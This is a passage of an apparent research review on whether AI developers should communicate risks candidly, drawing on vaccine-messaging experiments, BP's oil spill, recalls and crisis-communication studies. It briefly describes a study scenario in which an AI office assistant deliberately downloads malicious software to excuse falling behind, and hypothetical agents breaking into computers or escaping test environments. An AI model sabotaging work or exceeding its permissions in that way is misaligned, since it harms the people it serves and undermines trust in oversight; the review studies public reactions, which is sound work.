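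Demand may matter more than any of this. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had ordered too many reactors for demand that never appeared, and AI companies are now building data centers based on their own demand forecasts. An incident might slow the AI industry less than Just Security expects if those forecasts are right. If they are too high, people may blame an incident for a slump that had already begun.

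## Experiments in which bad news follows a confident or a candid message

The surveys after nuclear accidents lacked a comparison group that had heard a candid message before the same accident, but experiments can include one. Researchers randomly assign people to a confident or a candid message, give everyone the same bad news, and measure trust before and after. Most of these experiments concern Covid-19 vaccines. Governments had to make claims about the vaccines in late 2020, before anyone could be sure the claims were true.

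### A vaccine that worked less well than announced

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine on the news. In the confident version, the representative said that the vaccine was "60% effective", that there was a very good chance it would work for the listener, and that the government would be able to lift its restrictions. In the candid version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things "we don't know yet", but still called the vaccine the best available option.

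Everyone then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and finding that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective. Participants rated their trust in the representative from 1 to 5 after the announcement and again after the research. The two groups were equally trusting at first. Trust then fell in both, but further among people who had heard the confident version, who ended up less trusting than the other group (d = 0.34).

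The statistic d (Cohen's d) expresses the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary spread of answers:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation is about one point on the five-point scale, a d of 0.34 is a gap of a third of a point. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the candid group would be more trusting than one from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages made no difference. The margin of error runs from 0.12 to 0.55, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost negligible to moderate.

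This is backfire in the strict sense, because the confident speaker started with no advantage, fell further and ended lower. By the break-even formula, a message that gains nothing at first and loses something later has an expected loss, however unlikely the bad news is.

The effect on people's intention to get vaccinated was weaker. Intention fell more steeply in the confident group, but the final gap between the groups was only d = 0.20 and missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072). Batteux and colleagues conclude that unwarranted confidence damages trust in the speaker more than it reduces willingness to take the vaccine.

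The candid message differed from the confident one by giving a range, explaining the range, and using softer wording about what the vaccine would achieve. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The candid message was also closer to the true figure, which was 10 points below the bottom of its range and 20 points below the confident estimate. People may therefore have rewarded accuracy as well as honesty.

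The bad news affected trust far more than the wording of the announcement did. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.37 for the drop in trust over time and 0.03 for the extra drop in the confident group. A candid speaker should still expect to lose a good deal of trust when things go wrong.

### An all-clear that turned out to be wrong

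AI developers more often announce that tests found no serious problem than that a product is 60% effective. The closest experiment to the first kind of announcement is by Charlotte Dries of the University of Potsdam and her colleagues, and Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes it. They gave each of 800 people one of four versions of a statement by a public health authority about an invented Covid-19 vaccine called CraVAX. In all four, the authority reported no apparent link between the vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle.

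The first version expressed no doubt. The second expressed uncertainty without explaining it. The third attributed the uncertainty to the small number of people who had received the vaccine so far, and the fourth attributed it to the difficulty of tracking what happened to patients. Participants then read new evidence that the all-clear had been wrong.

The authority kept more trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do any harm. Dries told Undark that the set-up was very artificial and that she could not say from this study whether more openness would have preserved trust during the real pandemic. Her participants were also mostly young, educated and used to the internet.

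### Bad news within the stated range

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2024) surveyed 2,165 people in Britain on 22 December 2020, as the country's vaccination program was getting under way. They showed respondents information from the manufacturers of a hypothetical vaccine. Some people read about its effectiveness and others about its safety.

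The best estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness was always 90%. One group saw only that figure, a second also saw a range of 83% to 97%, and a third saw the range with the reasons for it. The safety estimate was that 2 people in 10,000 would develop serious side effects, with a range of 1 to 6. After some unrelated questions, participants imagined that a few months had passed and the manufacturers had updated their results. The new figure was the pessimistic end of the original range, either 83% effectiveness or serious side effects in 6 people out of 10,000.

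At the first stage, admitting uncertainty did not reduce willingness to get vaccinated. The only measurable drawback was that people who read the safety range with its explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, possibly because the explanation mentioned that side effects might emerge later.

After the update, people who had seen an effectiveness range were more willing to get vaccinated than people who had seen only the single figure. The pattern for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. The groups hardly differed in how safe or effective they rated the vaccine.

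The clearest differences appeared when participants judged whether the update matched what they had expected:

| What people saw at first | Effectiveness: "as expected" | Effectiveness: "a little less" | Safety: "as expected" | Safety: "a little less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 11% | 80% | 36% | 45% |
| Range | 30% | 59% | 46% | 35% |
| Range with reasons | 32% | 57% | 48% | 32% |

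Stedtnitz and colleagues think a candid message works by making bad news less surprising, and the table supports this explanation, but it also shows that the protection was limited. Even after reading that effectiveness might be as low as 83%, most people thought an 83% result was worse than they had been led to expect, apparently because they remembered the 90% figure.

In the safety columns, the rate of serious side effects had tripled from two to six in 10,000, yet more than a third of the people who had seen only the original figure said the update was about what they expected. Both rates may have felt like "hardly anyone". If so, when an AI developer triples its estimate of a very unlikely disaster, few people may react until the disaster happens.

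The experiment did not measure trust in the manufacturer, so it is only indirect evidence about backfire. The predicted benefit of candour also depended on the outcome falling within the stated range. In the earlier experiment, the 40% vaccine fell outside the range and candour still helped, which suggests that a near miss does not remove the benefit. Neither experiment tested a result far outside the range. A developer that gave a narrow range and missed it by a wide margin might look worse than one that gave no figures.

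### Forecasts of attacks, disasters and profits

Batteux and colleagues summarize three earlier experiments that tested the same thing with other kinds of forecast. In the first, people learned of a terrorist attack and saw what intelligence forecasters had predicted. They found forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less to blame. In the second, unlikely geological events occurred after forecasts that had been either certain or uncertain, and there was no evidence that either kind damaged the forecaster's credibility more. In the third, predictions of investment returns were wrong. People thought less of forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but they did not pull out of the investment.

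In both the investment and vaccine results, as in the French reaction to Chernobyl, people blamed the speaker without abandoning the product. That might reassure an AI company that cares mainly about subscriptions, but it should not reassure one that wants regulators and the public to believe what it says.

The geological result is more troubling for the case for candour, because it most closely resembles the forecasts that matter in AI. A reader can check whether a vaccine's effectiveness fell inside a predicted range, but a power blackout caused by an AI system either happens or does not. If a developer had put the chance at between 2% and 10%, the blackout would not show whether the range was right, and people may remember only that the company called it unlikely. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, note that a number, with or without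 a range, may make bad news easier to accept than a word such as "unlikely" does.

### What candour costs before anything goes wrong

Most bad news never arrives, so a company also needs to know whether a candid message lowers trust in the meantime. On average, it seems to have almost no effect. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 studies found none individually. The seven studies without major design flaws also showed no overall effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (d = 0.09), an effect too small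 to notice in practice.

There are reasons to be cautious about the average. In 18 of the 28 experiments, the supposedly certain message included words such as "about" or "maybe", according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026). Comparing a hedged message with a slightly more hedged one will tend to show no difference. Leaving out uncertainty is also different from actively reassuring people. Almost all the experiments measured trust straight after people had read the text, so they mainly capture short-term effects on trust.

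#### Vague doubt costs more than a range

The effect also differs fairly consistently with the kind of doubt expressed, which the average does not show. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a numerical range around Covid statistics slightly reduced trust in the numbers but not in their source, while stating only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

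Other experiments in which doubt lowered trust used similarly loose or sweeping language. Gretton and Mastroianni describe one in Spain about an imaginary outbreak of H7N3 flu, in which the head of the health ministry spoke with either certainty or doubt. The doubtful version, which Batteux and colleagues quote, included the words "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". People trusted the ministry less after this version, and adding that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks did not help. In a German study, a scientist lost trust by calling his or her own result about long Covid "of limited significance", which could reasonably have made listeners wonder why the scientist was reporting it.

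People also react badly when they hear that the evidence is poor. In three experiments with 6,489 people, *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that calling the evidence low or uncertain in quality reduced trust in the information, and that giving a reason did not restore it. Hearing that experts disagree is worse still. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found no case in which communicating disagreement had a positive effect, whereas numerical ranges had either a positive effect or none.

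This is a problem for AI developers, because much of their uncertainty is of the kinds that hurt credibility most when disclosed. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the evidence is thin. An honest summary would have to mention both. Other risks are easier to quantify. A company can test how often attackers get past a safeguard and publish the result with a margin of error. It could be candid about that uncertainty with little loss of credibility, and it would be addressing the kind of failure most likely to embarrass it.

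The speaker also matters. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment on the side effects of an acne drug, in which people found a speaker less credible for giving the risk as a range rather than a single figure. A narrow range reduced credibility when the speaker was a drug company, but not when it was a local doctor. People may give a doctor the benefit of the doubt and assume that a company has chosen its range to suit itself.

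#### The product may pay instead of the speaker

Candour can make people less keen on what a speaker is offering, even when it doesn't reduce their trust in the speaker. *Navigating doubt*, a 2026 experiment, found that uncertainty about a new treatment made people think it was less effective and made them less willing to accept it, whatever the reason for the uncertainty.

A 2021 study by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's negative features "decreases acceptance but increases trust". But Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that, in that study, frank bad news reduced willingness to get vaccinated barely more than vaguely reassuring phrases such as "sufficiently effective". People who hear such a phrase may well assume that the real figure is disappointing.

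A drop in acceptance means fewer vaccinations for a health authority and lost sales for an AI company. The executives who write the company's messages will see the lost sales long before any benefit from having been honest about the risk of an incident.

### Candour and people who already disagree

An average effect of zero could also come from two groups of listeners reacting in opposite ways. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found such opposite reactions in two American experiments. In the first, the researchers asked 601 people how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were, then told them either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis) or that they were not. In the second, they asked 1,001 people about extreme weather and told them either that hurricanes had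 become more frequent since 1900 or that they had not. In each experiment, half the statements admitted uncertainty.

When a statement admitted no doubt, people's trust in its source depended on whether they already agreed with it. In the hurricane experiment, people whose beliefs were one standard deviation closer to the evidence trusted the source 0.46 standard deviations more. When the statement admitted uncertainty, that difference fell to about 0.05, so prior beliefs hardly mattered. Admitting uncertainty raised trust among people who disagreed with the message and lowered it among people who agreed. The vaccine experiment showed the same pattern, but the difference fell less, from 0.53 to 0.27.

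Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. People who were skeptical or neutral trusted the balanced messages more, and people with positive views trusted both equally. On that evidence, candour does not reduce trust among supporters, though the balanced messages contained more than uncertainty.

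If this pattern holds for AI, a developer that admits doubts about its safeguards should gain trust from the public, most of whom already distrust AI, but may lose some among enthusiasts. That could help explain why companies underrate candour. Executives first see the reactions of their customers, investors and staff, who are more enthusiastic about AI than other people.

Expressing doubt probably increases skeptics' trust by making a claim sound closer to what they already believe, as Dries and colleagues propose. A skeptic could therefore come to trust a developer more because the developer now seems to agree that its product is dangerous. But that added trust would not persuade anybody to support lighter regulation.

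### Warnings about AI

Two studies from 2026 tested how warnings about AI affect an audience. Nothing went wrong after the warnings in either study, so the results are evidence only about the downsides of candour before an incident.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes*," asked 500 American adults about using chatbots for health information. One group of 116 saw only the small-print disclaimer that commercial chatbots display, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a harmful answer. The cards were about either AI in general or health in particular, and some groups also read why language models make such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, loneliness and arthritis.

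People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale, d = –0.45). They also rated the chatbots as less competent, less honest and less interested in their well-being, and were less willing to follow their advice. Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards. Explaining how the errors arise had no significant effect on trust.

The warnings did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Their confidence was 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the disclaimer group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the warnings became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability, but they still preferred a chatbot for emotional companionship.

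The bland disclaimer's 0.45 lead in trust is much larger than any lead that bland messages had over candid ones in the vaccine experiments. If an incident then lowered trust in the bland company by an extra 0.34, the figure from the British vaccine study, people would still trust that company slightly more, as in case A of the first table. However, this calculation mixes two kinds of trust. Zhou and colleagues measured trust in chatbots, not in the companies that make them, and the warnings came from researchers. Someone could decide that a chatbot is unreliable and think better of a company for admitting it. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of trust in one experiment.

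The lower trust may also have been a good thing. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood language models least trusted them most, and the warnings narrowed that gap. Dries told Undark, borrowing from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that trust is valuable only when people place it in something trustworthy. Users who relied on a product for the wrong things would have been the angriest after a failure, though its developer may reasonably regret losing them.

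#### A talk on extinction at Harvard

The second study concerns a much more alarming message. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely the audience thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

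Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which was a rise of only one band because people chose from seven broad bands. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

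The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and was already far more worried than most. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%. About 180 people attended, so half of them are missing from the matched results. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree.

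With those reservations, the study suggests that people who have not heard the arguments can become more worried in a single evening. It does not show whether their trust in Soares changed. Soares also has no AI product to sell. An AI company that gave the same talk would presumably also make people more afraid, but some of them would ask why it was building AI, and others would suspect a sales pitch, as critics of AI executives' warnings already do.

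### Would an AI company get the same result?

The vaccine experiments produced similar enough results that we can be fairly confident of a small effect under the conditions they tested. An AI company would face quite different conditions after a serious incident.

Every participant had read the earlier message a few minutes before the bad news. Real listeners would have had months or years to forget it, and most would never have heard it. Batteux and colleagues admit that people who have forgotten a message cannot notice that new information contradicts it, but add that the media will remind them in a crisis. That seems right, though journalists are more likely to quote a confident promise than a careful range. A reassuring message may therefore harm a company even among people who missed it the first time, while a candid one protects the company only if somebody quotes it.

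The speakers were different as well. In two of the main experiments, the speaker represented a government or a public health authority rather than a company with shares to sell. Batteux and colleagues speculate that people may take doubt as a sign of honesty in a politician and of incompetence in a doctor. It isn't obvious whether people would see an AI company more like the politician or the doctor. The experiment with a vaccine manufacturer is the best guide we have. Candour did little harm in it and helped slightly, but the experiment did not measure trust in the manufacturer. Participants in the British government study rated their trust in the government's handling of the pandemic at only 2.1 out of 5. Candour still helped, which is mildly encouraging for an industry that few people trust.

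The bad news was mild. A vaccine that is 40% effective is a disappointment, but nobody in the story was hurt. In the manufacturer experiment, average ratings fell by less than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale after the update. An attack that cut off a city's water would be far worse, and the experiments don't show whether it would widen or narrow the gap between candid and confident speakers. People might feel betrayed by a company that had promised them safety, or they might be so angry about the harm that they wouldn't care how the company had worded its warnings. Only the terrorism study described a disaster. Its results favored forecasters who had admitted doubt, but those forecasters had no part in the attack, whereas an AI developer may have built the system that caused the harm.

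That difference may matter more than any of the others. A vaccine official who admits uncertainty is talking about a fact that more data will settle, while an AI developer is talking about something it made and chose to release. After an incident, people may therefore judge the developer truthful but reckless.

Participants also never learned that the confident speaker had known better, whereas the public did learn this after Fukushima. In this respect the experiments probably understate the danger of reassurance.

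Real companies also repeat their messages. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens to trust when a speaker repeatedly admits uncertainty. Listeners might come to expect revisions, or they might tire of a company that always seems unsure. Reminding people how often Covid guidance had changed lowered their opinion of experts, but, encouragingly, the drop was smaller when they first read a short explanation that change is normal and reflects scientific progress. An AI developer could say the same about its safety estimates, provided that they do change.

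A better test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people a reassuring, candid or alarming message from a named AI company, wait a few weeks, report an incident, and then ask separately about the company's honesty, competence and intentions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 136 people in each group to complete the study. For a difference of 0.2, they would need nearly 400. Like the experiments above, which included only members of the public, this test would measure only public trust. A regulator who can demand documents and inspect a laboratory may judge a company by different criteria.

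## Evidence from company crises

Company crises provide some of the conditions that the vaccine experiments lacked. The harm was serious, customers were spending their own money, and in the best-studied case people had seen the reassuring message for years.

### BP's advertising and the oil spill

From 2000 to 2008, the oil company BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a new sunburst logo and commercials about protecting the environment. The campaign worked. In a 2008 survey, a third of respondents thought of BP as a green brand, and they ranked it the greenest of the big oil companies. In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and leaked about 206 million gallons of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors.

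Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that BP suffered less after the spill where it had advertised more, the opposite of what we would expect if reassurance backfires. They first measured how drivers responded to the spill, using about 5,500 gas stations in the eastern and central United States. They took the change in price at BP stations and subtracted the change at stations in zip codes without a BP station, which removes anything that affected all stations, such as the cost of crude oil. They did the same for sales, but only for customers who paid with a fleet card, which businesses and public bodies give to their drivers.

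| Month in 2010 | BP price, cents per gallon | BP fleet-card sales |
|---|---|---|
| May | –2.9 | –4.2% |
| June | –1.5 | –7.5% |
| July | –0.3 | –5.3% |
| August | –1.4 | –6.7% |
| September | +0.5 | –1.1% |
| October | –0.7 | –2.5% |
| November | +0.1 | –3.9% |
| December | –0.7 | –4.8% |

A fall of 2.9 cents a gallon cost stations up to 18% of their margin, which was only about 16 cents. Prices had mostly recovered by the autumn, but sales had not, even though officials had declared the well "effectively dead" in September.

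Barrage and colleagues then compared places where BP had advertised heavily with places where it had not. BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, which would make the advertising look more protective than it was. To address this, they counted the elections for mayor, governor and US senator that each area held during the campaign. Candidates buy advertising space that companies would otherwise use, and the election calendar has nothing to do with how drivers feel about BP. Differences in BP's advertising that come from the calendar are therefore close to random.

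By this method, an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area reduced the fall in BP's prices by 1.44 cents, about as much as prices fell on average. A simple comparison that did not use the elections also showed protection, but much less. BP's share of local stations fell by about 6% in areas with little advertising, possibly because owners switched brands, and did not detectably fall elsewhere. Advertising also seems to have protected BP most in areas with many hybrid cars and members of environmental groups, where one might have expected people to feel most deceived, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

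Barrage and colleagues think the advertising persuaded people that the spill was bad luck rather than negligence, as the cushion theory predicts. But gasoline purchases are weak evidence of trust. A driver can believe that BP lied about its environmental record and still stop at a BP station because it is on the way home. The gasoline was as good as before the spill, and for a while it was cheaper. The advertising had no detectable effect on fleet-card sales, perhaps because the price cuts had already brought customers back, or because people who drive for work choose stations differently from other drivers.

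The study also compares more reassurance with less. Nobody knows how drivers would have reacted if BP had spent the same money explaining what could go wrong in deep water, so the result does not rule out backfire in the strict sense. The advertising did not visibly make prosecutors more lenient, either. BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence that reassurance can protect a company, because it measures what people did rather than what they said they would do. The last advertisements also ran more than a year before the disaster, and the election method is fairly close to an experiment.

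### When a good reputation makes things worse

Rhee and Haunschild (2006), by contrast, found in *The Liability of Good Reputation* that more reputable carmakers suffered a larger market penalty after American recalls from 1975 to 1999. They had tested whether a defect would hurt a respected carmaker more, because buyers expected better, or less, because reputations change slowly. However, a larger fall does not necessarily mean a lower end point, as case A of the first table showed.

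Recalls are also ambiguous. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that researchers have treated them as bad news, as the result of short-sighted management, and as a sign of whether a company learns from its mistakes.

Research on corporate hypocrisy is more relevant to backfire because it takes into account what the company had said. In experiments published in 2009, Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz gave people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report that the company had behaved badly. People thought the company was more hypocritical when the statement came before the bad behavior than when it came after. When the statement came first, a vague one did less damage than a concrete one.

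That last result may explain much of the difference between BP's experience and the theory of backfire. In its commercials, BP asked questions such as "Can business go further and be a force for good?" and answered "We think so". An oil spill doesn't clearly disprove that. If BP had promised that its wells could not blow out, drivers might have been less forgiving. Similarly, an AI developer that says it takes safety seriously probably risks less backfire than one that says its agents cannot escape a test environment. This gives companies a reason to be vague, which is unfortunate because outsiders can check only specific claims.

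It may also matter whether the failure affects the product that customers buy. A recall involves a defect in the customer's own car, whereas the oil spill hurt fishermen and pelicans but didn't affect the gasoline that drivers bought. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files would be more like the defective car, but if it broke into a stranger's computer, subscribers might forgive the failure more easily than the victims or their government would, as with the spill.

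Rhee and Haunschild also found that the availability of substitutes affected the penalty. Substitutes seem likely to matter for chatbots, which are easy to replace, but they cannot be the whole explanation because gasoline is also easy to buy elsewhere. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, add that a product's reputation can have the opposite effect from its company's reputation. Most research does not separate the two, but they plainly differ for AI, since many people like their chatbot and distrust the company that makes it.

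Expectations and goodwill can also affect reactions at the same time. Kim (2014) tested this on the BP spill and found that people's expectations of the company and their satisfaction with it both helped predict how negatively they reacted. A reassuring campaign can raise both, so its net effect will depend on which it raises more. No study has varied the promise, the type of failure and the ease of switching together, so these explanations of why the results differ remain guesses.

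### Preparing people for a crisis

Instead of boasting or staying silent, a company might itself raise the subject of failure. In one version, which researchers call inoculation by analogy with vaccines, the company mentions a weak form of a criticism and then answers it, to prepare people for the stronger form. The usual alternative, bolstering, only praises the company.

Wan and Pfau compared inoculation and bolstering in 2004. According to Einwiller and Johar's *Countering accusations with inoculation* (2013), they found that messages sent before a crisis protected the company's image among people who already liked it but had no effect on people who were neutral or hostile. Wigley followed this up in *Relative effectiveness of bolstering and inoculation approaches in crisis communication*, using a real company's crisis. Inoculation, bolstering and messages about social responsibility protected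 the company's reputation equally well, but none protected people's general attitude to it. Only the messages about social responsibility made people more willing to buy its products.

Inoculation messages, which mentioned a possible failure, did no better or worse than praise. When no crisis followed, people who had read them rated Wigley's company higher than the control group did. In the chatbot experiment, by contrast, risk cards lowered trust. The results probably differ because only the inoculation messages answered the criticism they raised.

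Einwiller and Johar ran an experiment on an electronics chain that consumer advocates had accused of advertising bargains without stocking enough of them. One version of an advertisement explained how the chain kept its shelves full. Another was identical except that it began by acknowledging the criticism. Ten days later, participants read the accusation in a newspaper article. The researchers analyzed the 136 people who felt closest to the chain or most opposed to it. Opponents who had seen the acknowledgment believed the accusation less, their attitudes toward the chain suffered less, and they were less willing to spread the story. The acknowledgment made no difference among fans, because their loyalty was enough to make them resist the accusation without it.

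This result contradicts Wan and Pfau's finding about who benefits, and is more encouraging for an industry with many opponents. The ten-day gap also makes the study more realistic than the vaccine experiments, in which participants received the bad news within minutes.

However, inoculation usually mentions a criticism in order to reassure people, rather than to be candid about a risk. An example is "Critics say our model could help hackers, but our safeguards prevent it." Einwiller and Johar state that the method suits only false accusations. If the safeguards later fail, the company will have publicly dismissed a danger that proved real. Most of this evidence therefore concerns companies defending themselves against criticism, and little of it applies to a company whose critics turn out to be right.

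An experiment described in Communication Currents comes closer to a real warning. Some participants received inoculation messages about violent attacks on transport. After a violent event, they were less afraid of flying than others and more confident that the US Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration could handle a crisis. But the agencies had not caused the violence, whereas an AI developer would be warning people about its own product.

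A company can also wait and apologize. According to *Comparative Efficacy of Preventative Inoculation Treatments and Reactive Mortification* (2026), earlier tests on political scandals found that inoculating people beforehand and apologizing afterwards worked equally well. If that held for AI companies, executives would have little reason to risk frightening customers in advance. But political scandals often involve no physical harm, and an apology may work less well after a blackout.

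### Disclosing bad news first

After a failure, a company can announce it before journalists, regulators or victims do. Lawyers and psychologists call this stealing thunder. This candour differs from an honest forecast because it comes after the failure, and a company that spent years reassuring people can still do it.

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, cite many legal, marketing and psychological studies in which people judged wrongdoers more favorably when they confessed than when somebody else exposed them. They then pooled six experiments of their own, including some they might otherwise have left unpublished. Participants read about a politician or doctor named Brian who had, for example, accepted a prohibited donation. Either Brian or a third party revealed this. In some versions Brian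 also explained why he was confessing, or how he had discovered the problem.

Either explanation made Brian seem more trustworthy and credible than a bare confession did, but no more expert. This matches the earlier probability examples, in which honesty did not protect a developer's reputation for competence. The result also suggests that a developer could seem more trustworthy if it explains how it discovered a break-in by its own agents and why it is telling people, even before it knows how much they took.

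The evidence on companies is less consistent:

- *Softening the blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure helped only companies that had a poor reputation to begin with. They seemed more trustworthy for admitting the problem, while well-regarded companies gained nothing.
- Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) found, in *Should the shady steal thunder?*, that disclosing first did raise trust and willingness to buy when the organization had a good reputation. They tested 273 people in the Netherlands.
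- Kim and Lim, in *"Truth Sandwich" To Dispel Crisis Misinformation*, found a benefit to an organization's reputation among 483 social media users, in a crisis over false information.
- Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real cases and concluded that the strategy may not work the same way in Western and non-Western cultures.

*Weathering the crisis* (2016) is probably the most relevant study for AI developers. It found that companies benefited from being the first to disclose a crisis when people were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Many people already suspect that AI companies' warnings are advertising. They may suspect the same of a confession, particularly if the company also boasts about how capable the misbehaving system was.

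Investors do not seem to reward disclosure. *Stock market reaction to product-harm crisis response strategies* found that, over the first three days of a crisis about a harmful product, share prices fell 1.74% below their expected level when the company broke the news and 1.09% below it when someone else did. For a company worth $100 billion, the difference is $650 million.

That comparison includes only 28 companies that disclosed first, against 141 that did not, and companies may be most likely to come forward when the problem is too big to hide. In 2009, Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu found a similar pattern in American recalls, and suggested that investors take prompt action as a sign of large losses to come. A share price measures expected profit, so it can fall while customers' trust rises, but executives who own shares will notice the price first. The experiments also leave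 out the option that tempts companies most, keeping quiet and hoping that nobody finds out. Withholding information can be ruinous if it comes out, as it was for the self-driving company Cruise after an accident in 2023.

### Paying for a rival's failure

In an industry with a few similar companies, one company's failure can also reduce trust in the others, an effect called spillover. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that after the 2007 recalls of toys containing lead, toymakers with no recalls also lost sales of the kinds of toys that other companies had recalled. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that other German carmakers' American sales fell after regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on diesel emissions tests in 2015.

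The BP study has a milder example. When Barrage and colleagues added BP's close neighbors to the comparison group, the estimated drop in BP's prices shrank from 1.1 cents to 0.7 cents, which suggests that nearby stations had partly matched BP's cuts. Those stations earned less because of the spill, even though their customers had no reason to trust them less.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether people judge all AI systems by the actions of one. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone's work. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to behave immorally.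 The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans.

| Group that people judged | After normal behavior | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

One bad chatbot damaged the image of chatbots about as much as one bad human assistant damaged the image of human assistants, and the difference in the table could be chance. But one bad AI also damaged the image of AIs in general, while one bad human hardly affected the image of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans vary. They cite earlier work by Longoni and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people and found that an algorithm's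 mistake over government welfare lowered opinions of other algorithms more than a human official's mistake lowered opinions of other officials.

The "double standard" in the title refers to a difference in how much participants' opinions changed. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, they thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. The experiments asked about the morality of AI systems and never mentioned a developer, so participants could not have distinguished a careful company's AI from a careless one's. People who know the brands might or might not make finer distinctions.

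Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found in 2006 that a scandal spreads to a competitor more readily when the disgraced brand is typical of its category and the competitor resembles it. Leading chatbots closely resemble one another. Roehm and Tybout also found that a competitor's denial helps if the scandal has already spread to it, but can backfire if it hasn't, presumably because the denial gives people the idea. A developer that rushes to say its own agents would never do such a thing could therefore create the suspicion it wants to prevent.

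A candid developer can lose trust after a rival that reassured the public has a failure. Most people will not remember which company said what. Those who do may reasonably conclude that if one company's safeguards failed, similar safeguards elsewhere could fail too, and the candid company's honesty about risk does not show that its safeguards work. Its warnings may even make that conclusion easier to reach, since it had always said such systems were dangerous. New laws would also usually apply to the whole industry.

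A hypothetical example shows how much trust a developer could lose through its rivals' incidents. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and that an incident lowers trust in the responsible developer by 20 points and in each of the others by 10. Each developer should expect to lose 2 points a year from its own incidents (0.1 × 20) and 3 points from its rivals' (3 × 0.1 × 10). If candour halved the damage from a developer's own incidents but not from its rivals', its total expected loss would fall only from 5 points to 4. Much of the damage from a reassuring developer's incidents would also fall on its rivals, since each incident would take 20 points from the developer itself and 30 from the other three combined.

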